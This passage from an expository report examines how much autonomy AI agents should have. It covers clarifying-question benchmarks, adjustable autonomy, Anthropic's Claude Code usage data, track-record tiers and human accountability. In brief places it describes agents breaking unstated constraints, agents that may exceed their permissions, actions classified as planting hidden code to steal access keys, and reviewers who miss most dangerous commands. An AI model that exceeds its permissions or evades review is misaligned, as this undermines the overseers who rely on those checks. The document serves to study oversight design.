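*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, an early attempt in robotics to make a language model ask at the right moment. Suppose somebody tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one of them metal. KnowNo's language model suggests up to four next steps and estimates how likely each is to be right. The system adds "an option not listed here", then removes the implausible options using conformal prediction, the list-building method from the previous section. If one option remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks a person to choose.

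In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, but the language model had information about only some of those tastes. When the robot could ask for help, it completed 74% of 50 trials, against a target of 75%. A version that never asked completed 38%. The robot relied heavily on help, asking for it at 58% of the steps and in 92% of the trials. The method's statistical guarantee depends on the person giving faithful answers.

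KnowNo asks the user when several actions are plausible, without considering how much harm a mistake would do. If an alert could plausibly come from either a break-in or maintenance, a security agent built this way would ask about it on an ordinary server as well as a critical one, even though only the critical server justifies waiting for an answer.

### Whether agents notice what is missing

KnowNo checks for ambiguity before every step, but most language-model agents have to notice for themselves that something is missing. Many tests now examine whether they do. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took tasks that agents could usually complete, removed important details from the instructions and had agents attempt them with and without a tool for asking the user. A language model played the user and answered only questions about the missing details. The table shows the share of 100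 tool-use tasks that each model completed at least once in three attempts. It leaves out a fifth model, Gemini 3 Pro, because the paper gives two different figures for its gain from asking.

| Model | Full instructions | Missing details, without asking | Missing details, with asking | Attempts in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
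| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Asking the user recovered more than half of the lost performance for three of the four models, but none of them got back to its original score. On a set of code repairs, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of attempts, and its success rate stayed at 79%. On office tasks, every model gained only four to seven points.

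How often a model asks also depends on the test. On those office tasks, Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) used tasks from the same benchmark but reports rates of 52%, 23% and 0% for the same three models. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did ask, their first question came on average almost halfway through the work, when an agent may already have a lot to redo.

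Newer models do not seem to have solved the problem. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for users with different habits, many of whom leave some of their requirements unsaid. Those omissions were concentrated in tasks about finding information, where only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a question in more than 5% of cases. Of the 609 questions the agents asked in total, 24% were about something the user had left out, 53% were about something the user had already stated, and the rest had nothing to do with the requirements. When agents did ask about an omitted requirement on the information tasks, they went on to meet it in only 10 of 33 cases.

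Missing constraints may be the hardest gap to notice. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work) on 48 tasks. Different versions of each task omitted the goal, the context or the constraints, such as which files the agent was allowed to open, or made them vague. Across 20,160 runs, an unclear goal reduced the share of completed tasks by 57 percentage points. Unclear constraints reduced it by only two points, but they reduced the share of runs that obeyed the constraints by 73 points.

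An agent that breaks a rule nobody told it could have asked first. An agent that doesn't know its goal gets stuck, which gives it an obvious reason to ask, but it can finish a task without noticing that it lacks permission. Huang and colleagues did not answer the agents' questions, so they estimated the effect of answers by substituting results from runs with full instructions. They estimated that answers would have rescued much of the unfinished work but prevented few of the violations.

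A serious objection to relying on questions is that agents may not realize that they are missing information. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes agents in a simulated science laboratory whose instructions no longer included the rule for matching results to boxes. In the failures the researchers inspected, the agents chose a box without asking for the rule.

Training can reduce the problem. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to ask useful questions. It asked them for 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether a question was needed 84% of the time. But vague wording is easier to spot than a rule that nobody mentioned. If a company knows which gaps are dangerous, it can require the agent to ask about them whenever the records don't give the answer, however confident the agent is. All of these tests used artificial gaps. The next section covers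 how often a coding agent stops to ask in everyday use.

### The cost of an interruption

Another objection is that a question burdens the user beyond the seconds it takes to answer. Pu and colleagues list three burdens: the user has to switch between tasks, the work may stop until she replies, and too many questions make her lose confidence in the agent. The calculation for the critical server included only the wait. Asking still saves about $46,300 after the wait is subtracted, though, so the analyst's lost concentration would have to cost more than that to change the result. For small questions, such as what to call a file, the lost concentration could easily outweigh the benefit.

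Long questions may be less of a burden than pointless ones. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators compare pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, the annotators found the conversation with the higher attention cost more tiring 75% of the time. The questions' word count predicted their judgments only 57% of the time, barely better than chance. However, the annotators were reading transcripts, not being interrupted at their own work, so the study can't show how much a question disrupts concentration.

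An agent can take into account the burden its questions place on the user if it is told how busy the user is. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting for questions or that the user was a busy executive. Over 300 attempts, it asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second. The improvement from asking, measured by partial progress on the tasks, fell from 25.6 points to 16.7. The agent lost about a third of the benefit but asked fewer than half as many questions, which a busy user might prefer.

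A company can also make an agent's questions less disruptive. The security agent could save minor questions for the end of the analyst's shift and interrupt her only when a delay could cause serious harm. It could withdraw a question once it finds the answer, so she doesn't have to reply, although she may already have lost her train of thought.

### Wrong answers and careless ones

Users may also give wrong answers. KnowNo and the model by Wang, Liu and Wang both assume that users answer correctly, but an analyst can easily forget what a colleague told her or confuse two servers with similar names.

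Suppose the analyst answers the maintenance question wrongly 10% of the time, whichever answer is correct. The value of her answer for the critical server falls from about $54,200 to $39,300, which is still well worth a five-minute wait. If she is wrong about a third of the time, her answer is no longer worth the wait, because the agent would isolate the server by mistake too often. The agent also has to know roughly how reliable she is. If it treats every "no" as certain, it may isolate the server on evidence that is too weak.

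If the user doesn't know the answer, admitting it does much less harm than answering wrongly. When she says "I don't know", the agent leaves the critical server connected, as it would have done without asking, and has wasted only her time. The agent should make that answer easy to give and ask about things she can be expected to know. She may not know whether there has been a break-in, but she can say whether she logged in to the server after midnight. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which studies questions about software tasks, similarly separates whether users can answer a question from how useful the answer would be. It warns that extra questions can fill the agent's working material with irrelevant or unusable information.

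Needless questions might also make users careless, much as repeated approval prompts do. If more than half of an agent's questions are about things the user has already said, as in *PersonaCUABench*, the user has little reason to read the next one closely. This effect seems likely, but none of these studies tested it, and a language model playing a customer would be a poor test because it doesn't get bored.

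If pointless questions are the cause, the remedy is to remove them without losing the good ones. The review method that Zhang and colleagues tested did this fairly well. Compared with the same budget alone, it removed 20% of the questions with value scores of 4 or less but only 5% of those with scores of 8 or more. A company can also check whether its analysts have become careless by comparing their answers about maintenance with the work that administrators later record. If an analyst's answers are wrong a third of the time, the agent should stop waiting for them.

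## Changing the level of autonomy over time

The right level of autonomy for the security agent can change even if its tools stay the same. For example, a less experienced analyst may take over the night shift, or an update may change the kinds of mistakes the agent makes. Somebody then has to notice that the old level is no longer appropriate.

With adjustable autonomy, the agent's level of autonomy can change during the work. The user or the agent can decide to change it, or it can change according to a rule. The table compares these arrangements with a fixed level.

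| Arrangement | Who has to notice that a change is needed | What happens if they are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed level | The people who set it, at their next review | The wrong level stays in place until a later review |
| The user adjusts it | The user, during the work | She gives the agent more freedom after a lucky run, or goes on approving actions that don't need her |
| The agent adjusts it | The agent, from its own reading of the situation | It acts alone in the cases it has misjudged |
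| A rule raises or lowers it on evidence | Whoever checks and records the agent's results | Mistakes that nobody recorded earn the agent more freedom |

A level of autonomy can be too low or too high. Using the earlier figures, making the agent wait ten minutes for permission to isolate an ordinary server adds $12,000 to the expected cost of each alert. Letting it isolate the critical server at a probability of 0.8, instead of leaving that server connected, adds $40,000.

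Users who can adjust an agent's level of autonomy may not do so. *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace* (Salikutluk and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier study in which people chose how much an agent did for them when switching between electricity tariffs. Half raised it to a semi-autonomous level, the rest kept the lowest, and nobody chose full autonomy.

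### An agent that adjusts its own level

Salikutluk and colleagues tested agents that adjust their own autonomy in a computer game they built, where a person and a robot unpack delivery boxes on opposite sides of an office counter. The pair earn five points for each book or completed folder they put on a shelf and one point for each piece of trash they throw away. Only the person can pick up documents and only the robot can pick up their labels, so they have to cooperate to complete a folder. They miss a delivery if neither answers the doorbell in time.

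The robot had four fixed levels of autonomy, which differed in what it did when it ran out of work or noticed something more urgent. With no autonomy, it stood idle or continued its current task. At the low level it asked the player what to do, at the moderate level it suggested a task and waited for confirmation, and at the high level it switched tasks and told the player.

A fifth version of the robot moved between these levels according to rules the researchers wrote in advance. If the robot was confident about which color of label the player needed, it fetched the label; otherwise, it asked. Its level of autonomy also depended on the consequences of failure, the player's apparent plans, whether the player or the robot was better at the task, and whether changing levels would require the player to do something different. The player could overrule the robot at any time.

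Fifty people took part, ten with each version, and each played three eight-minute rounds. The table shows the average results. Players gave the ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Robot's autonomy | Team score | "Helpful" | "Intelligent" | Commands and replies from the player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 206.0 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 29.7 |
| Low | 197.4 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 25.9 |
| Moderate | 203.3 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 22.4 |
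| High | 210.9 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 8.4 |
| Adaptive | 220.0 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 13.0 |

The paper concludes that teams performed best with the adaptive robot, but none of the differences in score was statistically significant. The standard deviation within each group was 31 to 37 points, so the adaptive robot's nine-point lead over the high-autonomy robot could easily be due to chance. Teams with the adaptive or high-autonomy robot did accept significantly more deliveries than the other teams.

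Satisfaction was also mixed. Players rated the adaptive robot the most intelligent, but in pairwise comparisons, only its lead over the robot with no autonomy was clearly significant. They rated the moderate robot slightly more helpful and more capable. Many disliked robots suggesting changes to their plans, and players with the high-autonomy robot answered only 15% of such suggestions.

No mistake in this game did much harm. A player who received the wrong label could throw it away or find a document that matched it, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an agent wrongly gives itself more freedom in a case like the critical server. An agent's confidence is a risky basis for raising its own level of autonomy, because a security agent that wrongly classifies a nightly backup as data theft with high confidence would raise its level just when it should ask a person. The company could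 let the agent lower its level at any time but require a person or a fixed rule to raise it. The transfer-of-control strategies from Electric Elves, such as asking a person and then acting if no answer comes within a minute, fit this restriction if the company approves them in advance.

### Matching the level to the phase of the work

A company could also choose levels of autonomy in advance for different phases of a team's work. Hauptman and colleagues studied this idea for cyber incident response, the work of containing attacks and recovering from them. In *Adapt and Overcome*, 103 participants read ten short, varied scenarios and gave their views on how autonomous an AI teammate should be. The researchers then interviewed 22 of them.

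Hauptman and colleagues conclude that a team can set an agent's autonomy for each work cycle, based on how formal the procedures and how predictable the tasks are. The security agent might act alone during routine monitoring, where the company has written procedures, and consult the analyst more when an investigation turns up something unfamiliar. Salikutluk and colleagues summarize the same research as showing that people want agents to have more autonomy when the stakes are low and less when they are high.

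The study is good evidence of what people would accept, but surveys and interviews can't show whether a team would contain attacks faster or make fewer mistakes. Its advice also conflicts with the argument for acting quickly. An unfamiliar attack is unpredictable, which favors asking the analyst, but it may also be the attack that does the most damage while she decides. The agent can partly resolve this conflict with a holding action, restricting the server's traffic on its own and leaving the unfamiliar part of the decision to her.

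### How Claude Code users changed their habits

The largest body of evidence on how people adjust autonomy in real use comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The study used data from Claude Code and from other companies' agents that run on Anthropic's models.

Among Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approval, where the agent acts without manual approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

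Anthropic interprets experienced users' more frequent interruptions as a change in how people supervise. A new user who approves every action can refuse a bad one before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives the increase less weight, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". They still let about 91% of turns run without interruption.

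The reasons for the interruptions help indicate how much of this was supervision. The table shows the most common reasons in samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
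| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

In about a third of interruptions, users clearly gave the agent something it lacked or corrected something it had got wrong. They made others because they had what they needed or had changed their minds, so a higher interruption rate doesn't necessarily mean users catch more mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges that a higher rate may also reflect harder tasks.

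Claude Code also adjusted its own autonomy. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This suggests it has some sense of when it is unsure. However, the figures don't measure whether it asked at the right moments, and Anthropic notes that some of its questions may have been unnecessary.

### How risky the agents' actions were

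Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls by the other companies' agents, such as running a program or sending a message. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. People appeared to be involved less often when goals were highly complex (67% of calls) than when they were simplest (87%).

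The study also scored risk and autonomy from 1 to 10 and averaged the scores for groups of similar actions. Most actions were low-risk. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while trading cryptocurrency scored 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. Planting hidden code to steal access keys scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest-looking actions were security tests, but it could not tell which trades and thefts were real.

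Claude, Anthropic's own model, made all these classifications, including the reasons for stops and interruptions. Anthropic compared some of them with internal data but could not inspect the underlying records by hand because of its privacy rules. In the cases it checked, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement but sometimes found involvement where there was none, so the true share with human involvement is probably below 73%. But some companies may review their agents' work in ways that don't appear in the data.

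The estimate that 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible is easy to misread, because a programming task may involve dozens of harmless file edits for every step that matters. In a sample of almost a million calls, 0.8% is about 8,000 irreversible actions. If these occurred at random, an agent that made 100 calls would have a 55% chance of taking at least one. But they probably cluster in certain kinds of work, such as emailing customers, so many agents take none and a few take a lot. Claude also judged each call from its immediate context, which may not show whether a backup exists.

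### Four ways of working with a web agent

Averages across users can hide large differences between them. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to complete 20 tasks each with an agent that operates a web browser. Half the tasks were the same for everyone and half were the participants' own. Participants could pause the agent at any time, take over and hand control back.

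The researchers measured how often each person stepped in, how much of the work they then did, how late they did it and whether they returned control to the agent. An algorithm sorted the participants into four groups:

- *Takeover* users stepped in rarely and late, and then tended to finish the task themselves.
- *Hands-on* users stepped in often and alternated with the agent.
- *Hands-off* users let the agent work from start to finish.
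- *Collaborative* users stepped in selectively, usually earlier, and consistently handed control back.

People intervened to correct mistakes, to add preferences they hadn't mentioned, or to help with web pages the agent couldn't operate. Some stopped the agent before it had done anything wrong, because they feared a mistake they couldn't undo.

Two people may therefore interrupt equally often but need different things from the agent. A takeover user needs the work left in a state she can finish, while a collaborative user needs the agent to apply a correction and continue. The four types are only a rough guide, because the researchers told the algorithm to find four groups, and with 20 participants the average group had five people.

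Guo and colleagues also trained models to predict when a user would intervene, so that an agent could ask at those moments. They report that training improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points over the untrained models. The better of the two trained models was right at 85.3% of steps, but a rule that always predicts no intervention would be just as accurate, because interventions were rare. The model was still more useful than the rule, which can never identify a good moment to ask, but the model was far from reliable at finding those moments.

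Sixteen people then tried an agent that used these predictions, and their ratings averaged 36.8% higher than those for an earlier version. Only four had also used the earlier version, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to versions, so the higher ratings may partly reflect different people or occasions.

### Earning autonomy on a track record

A company that doesn't want to rely on anyone's impressions can tie autonomy to results. In Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, a framework for teams that work with AI, each type of task has its own record and one of four tiers:

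1. The AI assists a person who does the work.
2. It produces the work, and a person reviews all of it before delivery.
3. It works alone, and a person checks a sample afterwards, starting with about 20%.
4. It works within fixed limits, and people handle exceptions and carry out periodic audits.

An AI system starts each new type of task as "unproven", however well it does other tasks. To advance, it has to complete at least three work cycles in the first tier, five in the second and eight in the third, with few errors and no critical ones. After a critical error it moves down immediately, and any team member can trigger this without formal approval. Bara makes promotion slower than demotion because teams under pressure tend to delegate too much too soon. If an error could do serious harm, the task can't rise above the second tier, even if the system has an excellent record.

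Bara hasn't tested the framework in the field and describes its numbers as estimates that need calibration. Counting cycles is also a weak test because a cycle may contain two tasks or two hundred, so it is better to count tasks.

Suppose the company wants to let the security agent close alerts that it considers harmless, provided that fewer than 1% of them are real break-ins. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of *n* correct decisions in a row would be 0.99^*n*. The company needs that chance to be at most 5%:

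0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

After 299 error-free trials, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. For small error rates, dividing 3 by the rate gives the approximate number of error-free trials needed. If one error occurs, the company needs about 473 trials in total to reach the same confidence. Restarting the count after each error would be a mistake, because even an agent with an error rate of 1% would eventually complete 300 error-free trials in a row, after about 1,900 trials on average.

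The number of trials depends on how much error the company can tolerate. The table shows the same calculation for other actions, using the action thresholds for the two servers and the earlier example of a cleanup that saves $10 but could destroy a $5 million database.

| Action | Highest acceptable error rate | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating an ordinary server | 83% | 2 |
| Isolating the critical server | 14% | 20 |
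| Closing an alert as harmless | 1% | 299 |
| Running the cleanup | 0.0002% | About 1.5 million |

For an ordinary server, two correct isolations would technically be enough, because a mistaken one does so little harm compared with a missed break-in. A sensible company would still want more, because two alerts in one night may well have the same cause. For the critical server, an agent that is right 80% of the time has only about a 1% chance of getting 20 in a row right, so the analyst would probably keep that decision. No realistic record could justify letting the agent do the cleanup alone, so the company should make a backup that the agent can't delete instead of waiting for 1.5 million good results.

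The calculation assumes that someone checks every trial and catches every mistake. If a reviewer catches only 14% of mistakes, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, an agent that is wrong 7% of the time will appear to be wrong 1% of the time. The company would then need more than 2,000 apparently error-free trials to reach the same conclusion. If it checks only a fifth of the agent's tasks, the agent must complete about 1,500 for the company to check 300.

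The agent doesn't need any autonomy to build a track record. It can recommend what to do with each alert while the analyst decides, and the company can compare its recommendations with what each alert later turned out to be.

### When a record expires

The 300 trials also have to resemble the agent's future work. A model update can make them unrepresentative even if it makes the agent more accurate overall, because the new version may fail on cases that the old one got right. Moving the agent to a new network can have the same effect. If the company buys a smaller firm whose administrators do maintenance at noon, 300 correct decisions on the old network are weak evidence of how the agent will interpret a midday shutdown on the new one.

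The same problem affects the autonomy certificates proposed by Feng and colleagues, which would set the highest level at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would apply to a particular combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. To get one, a developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument with evidence that the agent operates at a certain level and no higher. The outside body would then run its own private tests.

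Under this proposal, a change to the agent or its environment can invalidate the certificate. For example, a new tool for changing databases creates new situations in which the agent should ask for approval. The developer would then have to apply again, although a minor update could go through a quicker review.

A certificate could show that the security agent asks before isolating a server, so the company would know when the analyst will be involved. To decide whether she should be involved, the company would still need a track record of how often the agent's proposals are right.

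After an update, the company can quickly rebuild part of the record by running the new version on the 300 old alerts, as long as the developer didn't use those alerts to train it. This would show new mistakes on familiar cases but not how the agent handles a new kind of attack. In the meantime, the agent could return to recommending closures, at least for the kinds of alert where its answers have changed. A company that rents its model from a provider also needs to know when the model changes, or it may keep relying on the old version's record.

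### Whether growing use shows justified trust

People are using agents more, and the heaviest users give them the most freedom. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. These trends would only show that agents have earned this trust if people grant autonomy because they have seen the agent do well, and if what they have seen is a good guide to its mistakes.

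Some of the rise in auto-approval may come from cautious users leaving rather than from users becoming more trusting. The Anthropic data on experience covered people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anybody who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared five months later had averaged about five sessions a day. People who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions.

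Part of the rise may also reflect users learning how to turn off manual approval, which Claude Code required by default at the time. Others may have turned it off because they were tired of it, which is not evidence that the agent had become safer. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default on most plans, so newer users on those plans start with a different setting.

Even careful users can't learn much about rare disasters from their own experience. A user who has completed 750 sessions without one can be 95% confident only that disasters occur in fewer than about 0.4% of sessions. At five sessions a day, that rate would mean a disaster every 50 days.

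Anthropic's own staff provide better evidence of justified trust. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is consistent with people intervening less because the agent had improved. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and the staff of an AI company may be unusually good at using its product. A more direct test would be whether users give the agent more freedom on the kinds of task where it makes fewer serious mistakes.

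### Whether agents could handle more freedom

Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". According to The Decoder, OpenAI makes a similar argument, as does Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. All three companies sell AI products, so they benefit if customers agree.

Anthropic's main evidence is how long Claude Code works before stopping. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and early January 2026. It rose steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that users were discovering abilities the models already had. The rise may also reflect product improvements or more ambitious tasks. The cutoff fell somewhat after mid-January as many new users joined.

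Anthropic contrasts these times with an estimate by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic notes that the two figures aren't comparable. Five hours is how long a person would need, and the agent might finish much sooner. METR's tests also had no real-world consequences, and the estimate is for tasks the model completes only half the time.

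Whether a 50% success rate is good enough depends on the action. A security agent whose alerts were right about half the time could isolate ordinary servers without approval, since the threshold for those is 0.17, but it would be far below the 0.86 needed for the critical server. The overhang argument is therefore probably correct for some of an agent's actions and wrong for others. A company that makes its analyst approve every isolation of an ordinary server is giving the agent too little freedom, regardless of what the average user does.

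The argument also concerns what an agent can accomplish, but a company has to consider whether the agent will respect its limits. A highly capable agent might still exceed its permissions, and a record of completed tasks could miss this because the agent may do its work perfectly while using access nobody meant it to have. The company should therefore also record every attempt by the security agent to exceed its permissions, including blocked attempts, and lower the agent's level of autonomy when one occurs.

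## Accountability and legal minimums of human control

A track record shows how often the security agent is right, but not who is accountable to the people harmed by its mistakes. The law also requires a person to be involved in some decisions, however good the agent's record is.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Responsibility, accountability and liability for a single mistake may fall on three different parties. Responsibility is the duty to get a task or decision right. Accountability means having to explain the outcome to others and face the consequences. Liability is a legal obligation to pay compensation or accept a penalty.

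Suppose the analyst approves a request to isolate the critical server, but there was no break-in. She was responsible for checking the request. The head of security, who bought the agent and decided how many requests one analyst should handle, is accountable to the company's directors. The company may be liable to customers whose orders it lost, and may try to recover the money from the agent's vendor. The agent can't pay, resign or lose a professional license. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, considers it reasonable to hold people accountable because society can't hold a machine to account in the same way.

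When many people are involved, each can blame someone else. After a chess-playing robot broke a child's finger at a tournament, an organizer said that the robot was rented, that its operators had apparently overlooked some flaws, and that "we have nothing to do with the robot". Thom Hawkins, who tells the story in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, sees this response as an attempt to avoid any responsibility.

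### What expected cost leaves out

Suppose the agent traces the break-in to an administrator's account and puts the probability that he did it himself at 0.8. The company could calculate an action threshold for dismissing him automatically. But if it dismissed everyone at that probability, one in five would be innocent. Each of them could reasonably ask what the evidence was, who made the decision, and how to dispute it. Telling them that the policy keeps average losses low would not answer those questions.

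Some people therefore hold that certain decisions need a person who can give reasons, answer questions and take the consequences, even if an agent would make fewer mistakes. A defender of the calculation can reply that the company has just weighted the errors wrongly. If a wrongful dismissal is 99 times as bad as keeping a guilty employee, the threshold for dismissal is a 0.99 probability of guilt, and the agent would have to investigate further or pass the case on. The company can also include the value of a hearing, where the administrator may explain that he reported his password stolen last week.

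This reply deals with much, but not all, of the objection. The administrator has no say in the costs the company assigns to his dismissal. Even a guilty employee arguably has a right to hear the reasons, although hearing them won't change the result.

The disagreement is about whether a person's involvement matters only because it prevents mistakes. If so, the company can measure how many mistakes its managers catch and remove them from the process if they catch too few. If it also matters that somebody takes responsibility for the decision, the company should keep a manager even if he doesn't make its decisions more accurate. On either view, a manager who signs dismissals without reading them is useless, because he neither catches mistakes nor knows the reasons for the dismissals.

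### The case against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, go further and argue that developers should not build such agents for any purpose. Their case has four premises:

1. As an agent becomes more autonomous, people give up control over what it does. At the lowest of the paper's five levels, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels it chooses between paths, selects tools and decides whether to continue, and at the top it writes new code and runs it.
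2. The more control people give up, the greater the risk to people.
3. An agent that can write and run any code may override human control, because its developers can't foresee everything the code will do.
4. Full autonomy has no clear benefit that would justify this risk, and agents that leave people some control offer a better balance.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which Mitchell and colleagues support by examining how autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. A false statement from a chatbot misleads its reader, but the same error in an agent can lead it to choose the wrong tool and then make further errors. Steps that look safe individually can combine to do harm. People are also more likely to misplace their trust in a system that is usually right. They also find that some benefits of agents, such as efficiency and help for users, grow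 with autonomy.

The paper cites a 1980 false alarm as a warning. US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error.

Mitchell and colleagues drew their list of benefits and risks from product marketing, industry surveys, news reports and earlier research. They did not measure how much harm agents do at different levels of autonomy, so the second premise rests on a plausible argument about what could go wrong, not on an observed trend.

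The paper also defines full autonomy in two ways. In its table of levels, any agent that creates and runs new code is fully autonomous, which would include an ordinary coding agent even if the user approves every command. Elsewhere, the paper limits the term to agents that do this "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude a coding agent confined to a test machine. The second definition makes the argument more convincing but applies to far fewer products.

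### Whether human control reduces harm

The argument also assumes that people use their control to prevent harm, but sometimes they cause harm with it. Elish describes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Automatic pumps began replacing the water, but the operators thought there was too much and shut the pumps off. More than a third of the uranium core melted. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the crew to fly the plane. One pilot raised the nose when he needed to lower it, and all 228 people on board died.

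The accidents at Three Mile Island and on Flight 447 show that people who take over in an emergency can make it worse. They don't show that the machines would have been safe alone, because the control room at Three Mile Island had no direct indicator of the cooling water level and the autopilot of Flight 447 couldn't work without airspeed readings.

Another reply is that limited autonomy can be safer than inattentive approval. Anthropic's testers stopped only about one dangerous command in seven, so an agent that needs approval from a similar reviewer is almost unrestricted in practice. If the security agent has no means of isolating the critical server, it can't cause a $600,000 outage that way, even when the analyst is asleep. The F-16's collision-avoidance system even saves lives by taking control away from the pilot.

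These examples refute the second premise as a general rule, but not the paper's conclusion. People fixed both systems' limits in advance and neither system could change them, so neither is fully autonomous in the narrower sense. The F-16's record therefore doesn't support giving autonomy to an agent that can rewrite its own limits.

Mitchell and colleagues also consider the hope that artificial general intelligence could help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. They reply that if developers build it, people should still keep some control. A supporter of full autonomy would have to show that human control would prevent these benefits, but none of the benefits the paper lists obviously requires giving up that control.

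### The moral crumple zone

Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had limited control over it. The crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person who absorbs the blame protects the reputation of the technology.

Less than two weeks after the accident at Three Mile Island, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error. But the plant's managers had ignored recurring problems with the filters that triggered the accident, and had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. News coverage of the Flight 447 crash focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet done so on that aircraft.

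Elish's third case is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognize the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's factory-installed automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. She may have been watching a television show on her phone, so she was not blameless. However, Uber had given her a job that people do badly. She had to watch a system that rarely required intervention and react within seconds when it did.

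Not every failure creates a moral crumple zone, in which a human operator takes the blame for what a system did. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. By the time the public heard about the accidents, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath of a well-publicized accident. She studies public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and a few chosen cases can't show how common the problem is.

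An analyst who approves an agent's requests is in a similar position to the safety driver. Suppose she receives 300 requests in an eight-hour shift and needs ten minutes to check one properly. She can check 48, or 16%. If three requests are dangerous and she picks which to check at random, there is about a 59% chance that she will check none of them. Yet the log will show her name beside all 300 approvals, and the manager who decided that one analyst was enough may not appear in it.

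Blame also affects her decisions. If the company punishes her only for outages, her safest policy is to refuse every request to isolate the critical server, at an expected cost of $80,000 per alert. If it punishes her only for missed break-ins, she will approve every request, and the expected cost rises to $136,000. The company should judge her by whether she decided sensibly with the time and information she had, and hold the manager accountable for the number of requests.

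MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a Pentagon instruction, which took effect on September 8, 2026, holds developers fully accountable for AI-generated code and requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to functions critical for safety or security. This is fair if the developers have time to read the code. The risk is that their managers will expect them to approve more than they can read, and they will be blamed for problems caused by a schedule they didn't set. The instruction also requires a record of the models and versions used, which would at least help investigators look beyond the person who approved the change.

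### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

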